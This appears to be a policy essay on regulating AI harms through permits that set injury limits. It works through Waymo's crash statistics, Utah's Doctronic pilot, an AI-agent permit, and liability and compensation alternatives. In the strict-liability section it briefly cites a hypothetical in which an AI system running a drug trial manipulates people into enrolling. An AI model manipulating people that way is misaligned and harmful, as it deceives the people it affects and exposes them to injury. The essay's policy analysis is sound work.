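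The Doctronic pilot shows how such conditions work in practice. Physicians were to approve prescription renewals for the first 250 patients and review those for the next 1,000 afterwards. The list of eligible drugs had nearly 200 entries, so 250 renewals would have averaged little more than one per drug. The state later required 250 for each group of drugs and removed two drugs from the list.

In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged the AI office to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The board argued that it was better placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The office refused, concluding that the system was "operating safely". After about three months the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial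 Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But physicians were still approving every renewal, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI are better evidence, and Doctronic rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office's additional duty to foster innovation is a good reason to let the medical board see the same data.

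Even this pilot lacks some parts of a take permit. Nobody has published a prediction of how many patients the AI will harm, or the rate at which doctors make the same mistakes, so the state has no baseline for a limit. Each agreement is also separate, and no rule adds up the harm from several companies that each stay within their terms. The pilot avoids the hardest problems because a bad acne cream rarely causes lasting injury. The office says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

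Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system may be a medical device and might then need review by the US Food and Drug Administration before sale. The office replies that its agreements do not affect the agency's authority, so they also do not protect Nolla from it. Nolla may need federal review as well as its Utah agreement, just as a wind farm with a permit for bats still needs another for eagles.

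## A worked permit for a driverless taxi fleet

A driverless taxi fleet comes closer than any other AI use to meeting the conditions for a permit, and California already licenses one. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The draft permit below starts from California's rules and Waymo's crash record. It adds a predicted number of injuries, a limit on them, and fixed steps to follow if the fleet exceeds that limit, as a wildlife agency would require.

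### What the law already requires

No company may run driverless cars on California's roads without a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles for each round of testing. To charge fares, the company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo obtained one such approval on 14 August (CPUC 2026).

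The application resembles a habitat conservation plan. According to California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must:

- state where and in what conditions the cars will drive;
- identify conditions they cannot handle reliably, which may include snow, fog or construction zones;
- submit a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe;
- show that it can pay for injuries, through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

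The DMV must then find that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the rules do not define the term, so the DMV has as much discretion here as the Services have in deciding jeopardy. The 50,000 test miles give little evidence about the risk. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a car that drove no better than they do would have an 83 percent chance of completing the test miles without one. The decision therefore depends mainly on the safety case and the DMV's ability to judge it.

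The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, does not approve driving software in advance. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while the automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. The first versions covered any physical contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, brought the threshold closer to the one for police reports (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) also mentions a federal push for new safety rules on autonomous cars.

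The order does not require companies to report how far they drive. California State Assembly staff counted 927 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA in 12 months, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders don't know how often their cars crash. California's new rules require mileage reports, and a permit should make them public.

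### Predicting the injuries

For taxis, the counterpart of the eagle model is miles multiplied by crashes per mile. Waymo reports these rates for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, whoever was at fault:

| Crash severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
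| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, describes the method.

Since Waymo has an interest in the result, the best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Teoh and his colleagues at IIHS removed duplicates from 1,692 federal reports, which left 977 incidents, and then dropped those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or had a human at the wheel. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, a test that 22 percent met. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles,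 against 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 percent less common than for human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The judgments are subjective, and Teoh and his colleagues warn that nobody could keep reading every report as fleets grow.

The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The analyses count different crashes over different years, and they also compare the taxis with different groups of human drivers. IIHS used drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which are often denser and more dangerous. Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report. Without that correction, the human rate across all its cities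 would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The overall advantage is robust, but its size in any one city depends on the method, so the permit should specify the method in advance.

The human benchmark is also open to argument. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) objects that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and that a fairer comparison would be with an attentive, sober driver. Waymo makes that comparison in simulations but cannot make it on the road, because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. The average is the right benchmark for deciding whether a fleet makes the streets more dangerous, since the fleet replaces the drivers included in it. It is too lenient for deciding how careful the company should be, and the company's own record is a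 better guide to that.

Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in Los Angeles in November 2025 and has too few freeway miles to compare with human drivers. The draft permit therefore covers only surface streets, and a company that wants to use freeways would have to make a separate prediction for them.

### Setting the limit

Suppose the company asks to drive 200 million miles in a year. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in March 2026, a rate of slightly more than 200 million a year (Waymo 2026). The cautious column below uses the 80th percentile, as the Fish and Wildlife Service does for golden eagles.

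| Crashes in 200 million miles | Human drivers | Best prediction | Cautious prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 754 | 135 | 144 |
| Airbag deployed | 322 | 59 | 65 |
| Serious injury or death | 42 | 2 | 4 |

The DMV would refuse the permit if the cautious prediction were higher than the human figure. This rule is the draft's equivalent of the jeopardy test. If the prediction were no higher, the DMV would write it into the permit as the limit. The limit would be a forecast, as in an incidental take statement.

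The draft uses the company's own record to set early warnings and the human rate to decide when the fleet must stop. Waymo could object that basing a limit on a company's own record gives a company with a worse record a looser limit. A common limit, such as half the human rate, would treat companies alike, but Waymo's injury rate could then almost triple before anyone had to act.

A fleet could also meet the overall limit while hurting more people in one group. The permit should therefore set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so that a later version of the software cannot protect its passengers at their expense. This has not happened so far with Waymo's cars, which have been in seven injury crashes with pedestrians and nine with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 93 and 65. Waymo's record is weaker for rear-end crashes, which are only 48 percent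 less common than with human drivers.

The taxi permit would protect its holder less than a wildlife permit does. The state would not punish the company for injuries within the limit, but injured people could still sue.

### A rate limit and a total limit

Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crashes per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). Most of the crashes were minor. The table starts from Waymo's present rate and uses invented growth figures to show how far total crashes and crashes per mile can diverge.

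| Year | Miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Total injury crashes | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 0.67 | 134 | 754 |
| 2 | 400 million | 0.50 | 200 | 1,508 |
| 3 | 800 million | 0.40 | 320 | 3,016 |

The limit of 144 crashes in 200 million miles equals 0.72 crashes per million miles. The company would never exceed that rate, but a yearly cap of 144 crashes would stop the fleet during the second year, even though the cars were becoming safer.

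The case for a rate limit depends on the taxis replacing human driving. If they do, stopping them would send passengers back to more dangerous cars. But if people take trips they would otherwise have skipped or made by train, the crashes on those trips are additional. Empty driving also matters. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's figures. Attributing all the crashes to the miles with passengers would raise the injury rate to about 1.3 per million miles. That is still a third of the human rate, and the comparison is harsh because human taxi drivers also travel empty. At Waymo's present rates, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose.

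A rate limit therefore seems right for judging the company's driving, but it would let the number of injuries grow without anyone deciding to allow it, so the draft permit would also cap miles. The company could drive 200 million miles, and could apply for more at any time by showing that its rate had stayed within the limit. The total of 144 injuries would be the rate limit multiplied by the mileage cap. The DMV would have a scheduled time to review the whole fleet, and a safe company would not have to stop driving. If several companies ran fleets in the same city, the DMV would add up their totals, as the fisheries agency does for dolphins.

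### Deaths are too rare to count

The fleet's death rate is the most important number and the hardest to measure. If a fleet kills people at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives N miles without a death is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. So after N miles without a death, a regulator can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/N.

In 2023, 1.26 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than that. NHTSA's lower early estimate for 2024, 1.20, raises the distance to 250 million miles, which would take a fleet driving 4 million miles a week more than a year. Showing that the fleet was 80 percent safer than human drivers would take about 1.25 billion miles without a death, or six years at the same pace.

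Federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 contained no deaths in crashes of highly automated vehicles. Waymo's 50 million driverless miles without a death show only that its rate was below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is five times the human rate. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but a count that ignores fault, as Waymo's does, has to include the crash. With one death, a fleet needs about 395 million miles to show that its rate is below the human rate. A count that considers fault would need someone independent to assign it.

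Comparing a fleet's fatal crash rate with the national death rate can mislead, because the two are counted differently. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A fleet counts every fatal crash its cars are in, so it will look worse than the national rate even if it drives equally well. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads that the taxis don't use.

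Because of these problems, the permit has to limit injury crashes, which are more common, instead of deaths. Waymo's cars have been in about 183 injury crashes, enough to estimate a rate to within about 15 percent. But injury crashes can stand in for deaths only if the two rise and fall together, and the evidence for this is mixed. About one injury crash in 18 is serious among human drivers, compared with about one in 61 for Waymo. A regulator who used the human ratio would have predicted ten serious crashes when only three occurred. Here the method overstated the danger, but it could also understate it, because a fault that rarely hurts anyone but kills several people when it does would barely change the injury rate.

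The permit should therefore also count dangerous errors that hurt nobody. California already requires reports of system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Each month, the company would report all of these and the miles it drove, by city, type of road and software version. The DMV would check the company's list of injury crashes against police and hospital records.

### Restrictions, rollback and a hard stop

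Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in certain weather, and it can suspend a permit. The rules leave the choice to its judgment. The draft permit would say in advance which event leads to which response:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 18 or more injury crashes in a month | The company adds no cars or areas until it explains the increase |
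| The same dangerous error twice, even without injuries | No driving on the type of road, in the area or in the weather where the error occurs |
| A serious injury that the car's own actions caused or made worse | The fleet returns to the previous software within a day |
| More injury crashes than human drivers over three months, a misleading report, or a serious fault that the previous software shares | The whole fleet stops |

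The trigger of 18 injury crashes a month is based on a fleet that drives about 17 million miles a month and averages 12 injury crashes. That fleet would reach 18 by chance about one month in 20, so the response has to be mild. If a fault doubled the injury rate, the chance of reaching 18 in a month would rise to nearly 90%.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, is a good test of these triggers. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before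 the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA.

A rate limit would not have stopped Cruise. The company said its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, and average drivers in San Francisco would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. The kind of error mattered more. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look, whereas every Cruise car had the same software and might have pulled over as this one did. Under the draft permit, the injury would have sent the fleet back to its previous software within a day, whereas the DMV took 22 days to act. If the previous version would also have pulled over, which seems likely, the whole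 fleet would have had to stop. The draft would also have required the fleet to stop because of the misleading report.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change how they behave after a crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. A hard stop can therefore end a company, so the permit should allow one only for faults that nobody can contain.

The DMV responded more narrowly to Waymo on 11 November 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways but did not restrict them on city streets. Waymo's cars had driven into active construction zones on 18 May, and the company had paused its freeway service, updated its software and started again in late July. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that three cars then entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco.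 The DMV called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction zone cases involved no injuries or collisions. In a separate incident, shown in a video that Paoletto describes, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

The second trigger in the draft would have produced nearly the same result, probably sooner. It would also have made Waymo prove that the repair worked before returning in July. The DMV now requires evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has not published a numerical standard. The 3/N rule can supply one. If the cars drive through 3,000 construction zones in a row without an error, with a trained person ready to take over, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that drove through 500 zones a day could still make an error every other day, so the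 DMV might reasonably ask for 30,000 zones without an error.

California's restriction also applies only within the state. The same software drives Waymo's cars in other cities, but Waymo withdrew from freeways there by choice. A federal recall applies to all of its cars. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, in Roads & Bridges, counts the recall over construction zones as Waymo's sixth. Earlier recalls covered flooded roads, stopped school buses, and collisions with gates and utility poles. A state that issues permits should require the company to report errors from everywhere it operates.

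### Software that changes every car at once

The limit of 0.72 injury crashes per million miles is based on data from cars that ran many versions of Waymo's software, and the next update could change every taxi at once. Waymo acknowledges that it pools the versions, but argues that separating the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers routinely pool data even from different manufacturers when they study features such as automatic braking.

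Pooling crashes across software versions is reasonable for judging whether the technology has been safe so far, but it could hide a bad update. Suppose a new version doubles the injury rate and runs for a month. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71, still within the limit, even though the update would have caused about 12 extra injury crashes. The permit should therefore apply its monthly trigger to each version separately and use the pooled record only for the yearly prediction.

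Updates also undermine the statistics, because the 3/N rule assumes that each mile is a separate trial. When three taxis with identical software enter the same closed road, their errors are not independent. This usually makes no difference, but a fleet's bad days can be far worse than one would expect from its average.

The present rules mostly regulate where and how the cars operate. Covington says that seven kinds of change require a permit modification, such as changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. An ordinary update to the driving software does not seem to be among them. For a modification, the company must submit a new safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about an hour, and even human drivers would have only about a one in ten chance of an injury crash over it.

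Requiring a new permit for every update would be worse, because it would delay repairs. The DMV wants companies to fix faults quickly, and its rules already require them to issue updates at least once a year and whenever traffic law changes. The draft would instead require a staged release:

1. The company tests the new version in simulation and with a safety driver, including on every error that led to an earlier restriction.
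2. It installs the version in a random tenth of the fleet for four weeks and compares those cars with the rest on the same streets.
3. If the DMV has not objected, it updates the other cars and keeps the old version ready for at least three months.

The second stage would not measure injuries well. A tenth of Waymo's fleet would have about one injury crash in four weeks, too few to detect even a doubling. The stage could detect a rise in hard braking or stuck cars, and its main value would be to limit a terrible fault to a tenth of the cars. Going back to an old version also has limits, since that version may not account for a new road layout or a change in the law. The company would have to keep updating the maps in both versions.

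The permit should not include a No Surprises promise. A landowner cannot control a disease that kills bats, but a taxi company decides when to change its software and should bear the cost if the change goes wrong.

### The same draft for an AI agent

Now suppose a company wants a permit for a general-purpose AI agent that writes software, sends email and uses other people's websites. The taxi company can list its roads, speeds and weather in its application, but the agent is meant to do whatever its users ask, so the applicant cannot describe where it will operate. If customers run the agent on their own computers, it is also unclear whether the developer or each customer should apply.

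The prediction fails next, because an agent's work has no unit equivalent to a mile. A task might take five minutes or three days, and involve reading one file or changing a thousand. There is also no human benchmark. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody knows how often human programmers accidentally damage a stranger's system per task. The agent's own past record would be a poor guide, because models change quickly and users keep inventing new tasks.

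Without a human benchmark, the limit for an AI agent would have to be somebody's opinion of how much damage is acceptable. It would also have to cover events of very different sizes. A taxi crash can kill a few people at most, so a limit of 144 injury crashes allows a fairly predictable amount of harm. Under a limit of ten incidents for an agent, putting malicious code in a popular program would count the same as crashing one website.

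Counting incidents is also harder, because a company may not discover for months that an agent copied its data. If an agent completes a million tasks without a serious incident, the 3/N rule lets the regulator be 95 percent confident that the rate is below three per million. At ten million tasks a day, that limit would still allow about 30 serious incidents daily. Some people will also try to make the agent cause harm, unlike the driver who might collide with a taxi.

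The response step carries over best from taxis to AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can return every user to the previous version within minutes, faster than a taxi company could update its cars. But it cannot do this for a model that people have downloaded, or undo what an agent has already sent.

Many of these problems would not arise with a narrower agent, such as one that installs security updates on a hospital group's own computers and cannot reach the internet. The group is the operator, each update is a countable unit, and the worst case is an outage at its own hospitals, which is serious but limited. The group could compare the agent's failed updates with those of its own technicians, start on a tenth of the machines, and keep a way to reverse each change. If the group later wanted the agent to work on its suppliers' systems, it would need a new prediction,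 as Waymo would for freeways.

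## Choosing between a permit, liability and a ban for AI harms

Under the draft taxi permit, the state would not penalise a company for up to 144 injury crashes a year. Wildlife agencies have never had to defend a number like that, because the deaths they permit are of animals. Before setting one, a regulator should consider the best arguments against licensing harm to people and whether another kind of rule would work better.

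### Arguments against licensing harm to people

Wildlife law mostly protects populations, so an agency can accept the death of one eagle if the species is doing well. People, however, have claims as individuals, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, around such claims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains it with the case of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. The theory compares Bob's objection with each other person's separately, without adding theirs together. Bob's is far stronger than any of them, so killing him is wrong. A regulator that justifies 144 injury crashes by the convenience of a million passengers adds up small benefits in the way this theory forbids.

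Offsets fail for the same reason. A cyclist who loses a leg to a driverless taxi is not helped when another cyclist gets home safely.

The injured cyclist did not agree to the risk either. Passengers accept the company's terms when they book a ride, but pedestrians and cyclists do not. Human drivers at least expose each other to similar dangers, while a taxi company's owners may live far from the streets where its cars drive.

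Finally, a permit can make harm seem acceptable. Once the state has published an allowed number of injuries, the company can tell an injured person that the injury was within its allowance, and managers may stop trying to prevent crashes they no longer expect to be held responsible for. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, sees a similar fault in risk regulation generally. Regulators usually assume that people will use the technology, so they discuss how to make it safer but seldom whether to allow it. Risk regulation can also make political decisions, such as which percentile to use for a permit's limit, look technical.

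### Why a stated limit may still be fair

Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would be unworkable because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any resident could then veto a neighbour's driving. Its entry on risk suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driverless taxis may meet this standard. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had, so cyclists are safer if the taxis replace human drivers. Biased lending software does not meet it, because the applicants it wrongly refuses get nothing in return.

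Governments already tolerate predictable deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and regulators approve medicines they know will kill a few patients. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at more than $13 million when it compared safety projects. These examples don't prove that the tolerated deaths are justified, but they show that refusing to write down a number of deaths doesn't bring it to zero. A cyclists' group can challenge a limit of 144 in public or in court, but it has much less to challenge when a company has privately judged its risk "acceptable".

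The contractualist objection is harder to answer, and the answer depends on when one judges the risk. Endörfer uses the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Judged before the accident, each person's burden is much smaller than that of giving up air travel, so nobody could reasonably object to the flights. But everyone knows in advance that about ten of these people will be injured. Judged from the position of those ten, the objection to the flights outweighs any traveller's objection to stopping them, and air travel would have to stop, along with much of ordinary life.

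Endörfer would allow such activities on condition that the people they injure are compensated. He argues that judging an activity only by its risks beforehand cannot explain why Jeb is owed compensation. If losing an arm warrants $5 million, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it warrants $5, so an airline that had given every resident $5 would owe Jeb nothing more. That seems callous, and most people would agree that he deserves the $5 million. The argument applies directly to permits, because a limit of 144 crashes is an official forecast that some people will be hurt.

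Two other papers suggest further restrictions. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that a person known to be in danger has a stronger claim than a statistical victim. If so, a permit should not cover a fault that the company knows endangers a particular person, such as a wheelchair user whose usual crossing its cars keep misreading. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) distinguishes a risk's probability from a second measure, linked to whether the harm would be normal or abnormal. The distinction counts somewhat against permits, because injuries within a forecast are a normal result of running the fleet rather than freak accidents.

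A limit on the total can also spread the risk unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each. The first has fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 1, but many people would think it worse. This is another reason for the taxi permit's separate limits for cyclists and pedestrians, and a reason to set a limit for each neighbourhood.

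### Paying the victim: the US vaccine programme

The United States has run a compensation fund for a useful product that occasionally injures people since 1988. Congress feared that lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages, so it took away most of the right to sue and created a no-fault programme in its place. Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) sets out the process:

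1. The injured person files a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, rather than the manufacturer. One of up to eight specialist court officers, called special masters, decides it.
2. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, the claimant needs a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a timing that fits.
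3. A successful claimant receives medical costs, lost earnings and damages for pain, but no punitive damages. The award for a death is $250,000. The fund can also pay the lawyers of people who lose, if they had a reasonable claim.
4. The claimant then chooses between accepting the award, which ends the right to sue, and rejecting it and suing the manufacturer. Even then, nobody can generally win damages for side effects that were unavoidable.

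A tax of 75 cents on each vaccine dose pays for the awards. According to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that reviews the medical records, the court had decided 26,670 claims by August 2026 and found half of them eligible for payment. Claimants had received about $5.0 billion, or roughly $378,000 per award, and lawyers another $650 million. About 60 percent of the awards were settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. HRSA reports about one compensated person per million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its own figures of 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses give about two.

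The programme has weaknesses. Claims take two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 were pending in September 2025. Congress set the death award in 1986 and has never raised it, so inflation has removed about two thirds of its value. Politics can also affect who gets paid, because the Secretary can change the table. The government added shoulder injuries in 2017, issued a rule in January 2021 to remove them, and then rescinded it.

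COVID-19 vaccines come under a different fund, which offers much less. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June the program had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible and paid 90. Many claimants failed to send the required records, so the two funds' success rates are not directly comparable. Still, the figures show a risk of replacing lawsuits with a fund, since the manufacturers keep their legal protection however few people the fund pays.

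A levy on driverless taxis would be affordable. At $378,000 each, the 134 injury crashes expected in 200 million miles would cost about $51 million, or 25 cents a mile. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most crash injuries are minor and the vaccine programme pays only for fairly serious ones. But victims of taxi crashes can already sue, so the fund would be more useful where the cause is hard to prove, such as when software wrongly refuses someone housing benefit. A table of presumed causes could spare applicants from explaining how the software works.

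### What a permit shields its holder from

A section 10 permit makes the take it covers lawful under the Endangered Species Act. The government cannot fine or prosecute the holder for that take, and private groups cannot win a suit to stop it. The permit does not protect the holder from liability for deaths above the limit, unauthorised activities or breaches of other laws. A wind farm with a bat permit still needs local planning approval, and a neighbour can still sue over its noise.

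The legal protection in an incidental take permit takes no private claim away from anyone, because no individual can demand damages for the death of a wild bat. Equivalent protection for AI companies could leave a man who lost his leg because of an AI system with nobody to sue. Lawyers call this protection a compliance defence, in which a company defeats an injured person's claim by proving that it met the regulator's requirements.

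In American law, federal approval of a product bars some injury claims under state law but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which Kaminski cites, a catheter had burst in a patient's artery, and the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his family's state-law claims. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost part of her arm keep her award against a drug company, even though the government had approved the drug's label. Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

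In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors, who used their systems, if the developers published certain technical information. A defence like this gives companies a reason to comply and makes their costs predictable. But a developer would gain little by doing more than the regulator requires, even when it knows of a danger that the regulator has missed. Regulators will often miss dangers in AI systems, because developers know their systems much better than officials do.

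A permit for AI should therefore preserve private claims, as the draft taxi permit does. A court could still treat compliance with the permit as evidence that the company was careful. Wider protection for the company is defensible only if a fund pays the people who lose their right to sue.

### Four alternatives to a permit

Regulators could use rules other than permits for the same harms. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, and usually has to insure against this. Approval before release requires the company to prove that its product is safe enough, as a drug maker must. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A ban prohibits the activity. The entries below are judgments.

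| Harm | Strict liability | Approval before release | Reasonably practicable | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi crash | Strong: the victim knows whom to sue | Partial: short tests cannot measure injuries | Strong: many precautions are known | Costly if the taxis replace worse drivers |
| Biased lending | Weak: applicants rarely learn why they lost | Strong: test applications reveal bias | Partial: people dispute what is fair | Suits bias that has no business justification |
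| Suicide after talking to a chatbot | Weak: the cause is hard to prove | Partial: tests measure replies, not deaths | Partial: nobody knows how much each precaution helps | Possible for minors |
| AI agent that damages a stranger's system | Partial: the victim may not find the operator | Weak: nobody can list its tasks in advance | Strong: monitoring is a known precaution | Possible for unmonitored agents |
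| Catastrophe | Fails: nobody could pay | Useful if tests can reveal the danger | Weak: nobody knows which precautions are enough | Works only if other countries join |

### Strict liability and near misses

A person hurt by an AI system usually has to prove that the company was negligent. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver runs someone over, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that carried out the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if releasing the system at all was reckless. Weil would treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. The developer would then have to use what it knows about its own system instead of following a checklist.

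For products sold after 9 December 2026, an EU directive is due to hold the makers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of negligence. The victim must still prove that the product was defective, which Weil's rule would not require.

Weil responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that if a system's benefits exceed its harms, customers will pay enough to cover the damages. This is only partly convincing, because a company pays for all the harm but cannot charge for all the benefit. For example, a driverless taxi company cannot charge a cyclist whom a human driver would have hit. If Waymo had to pay for every injury while human drivers paid only when they were at fault, its fares would rise and fewer people would switch to the safer car.

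Strict liability fails when the harm exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay, because a larger disaster would then cost the company nothing more. Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk, revealed by the case, that such a system might cause a far larger disaster.

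Using damages for near misses to cover a catastrophe too large to insure works only if there are enough near misses for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable one if there are 1,000 near misses, but only ten times as large if there are ten. A catastrophe that killed a million people, valued at $13 million each, would do $13 trillion of damage. If insurers would pay up to $10 billion, covering that damage would take about 1,300 near misses for each catastrophe, each costing a company the full $10 billion, which is very unlikely.

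The remedy also requires somebody who has been hurt. Weil notes that nobody could sue over AI that spreads false information about an election. The AISI incident was a very informative near miss for regulators, but it caused no loss that anyone could sue over. Heavy damages would also discourage companies from reporting such events, whereas aviation learns from near misses by encouraging people to report them. Weil accepts that the approach may not be enough, and suggests requiring approval before release as a backstop if near misses prove rare.

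### Approval before release

Approval puts the burden of proof on the company before anyone gets hurt, and it can stop a dangerous product that liability would only punish. It suits AI with a fixed purpose. Guha and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 medical devices with AI by October 2022. They also give several reasons why licensing would be harder for general-purpose models:

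- Tests work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests do, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is released.
- Developers update models often, and regulators must decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA has begun to approve some future changes in advance.
- Agencies need experts whom they struggle to hire, and foreign or unlicensed developers can evade the rules.
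- Large companies can afford a licence more easily than small ones. The median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $985 million in one study.
- Established companies may lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

The 2023 essay's doubts about agencies have held up better than its doubts about what models can do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that officials can withdraw a model quickly, but not that they can judge one well. The FDA is under pressure to review drugs faster. Its median review of standard drug applications took 10.1 months in 2018, compared with 2.8 years for drugs reviewed between 1986 and 1992, and researchers suspect that it now accepts weaker evidence.

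Several of these criticisms apply equally to a permit with a limit for a general-purpose agent.

### As far as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an employer to protect its workers, and anyone else its work affects, as far as is reasonably practicable. The courts had already explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when a tunnel wall collapsed. The employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and in a prosecution the employer has to prove the disproportion.

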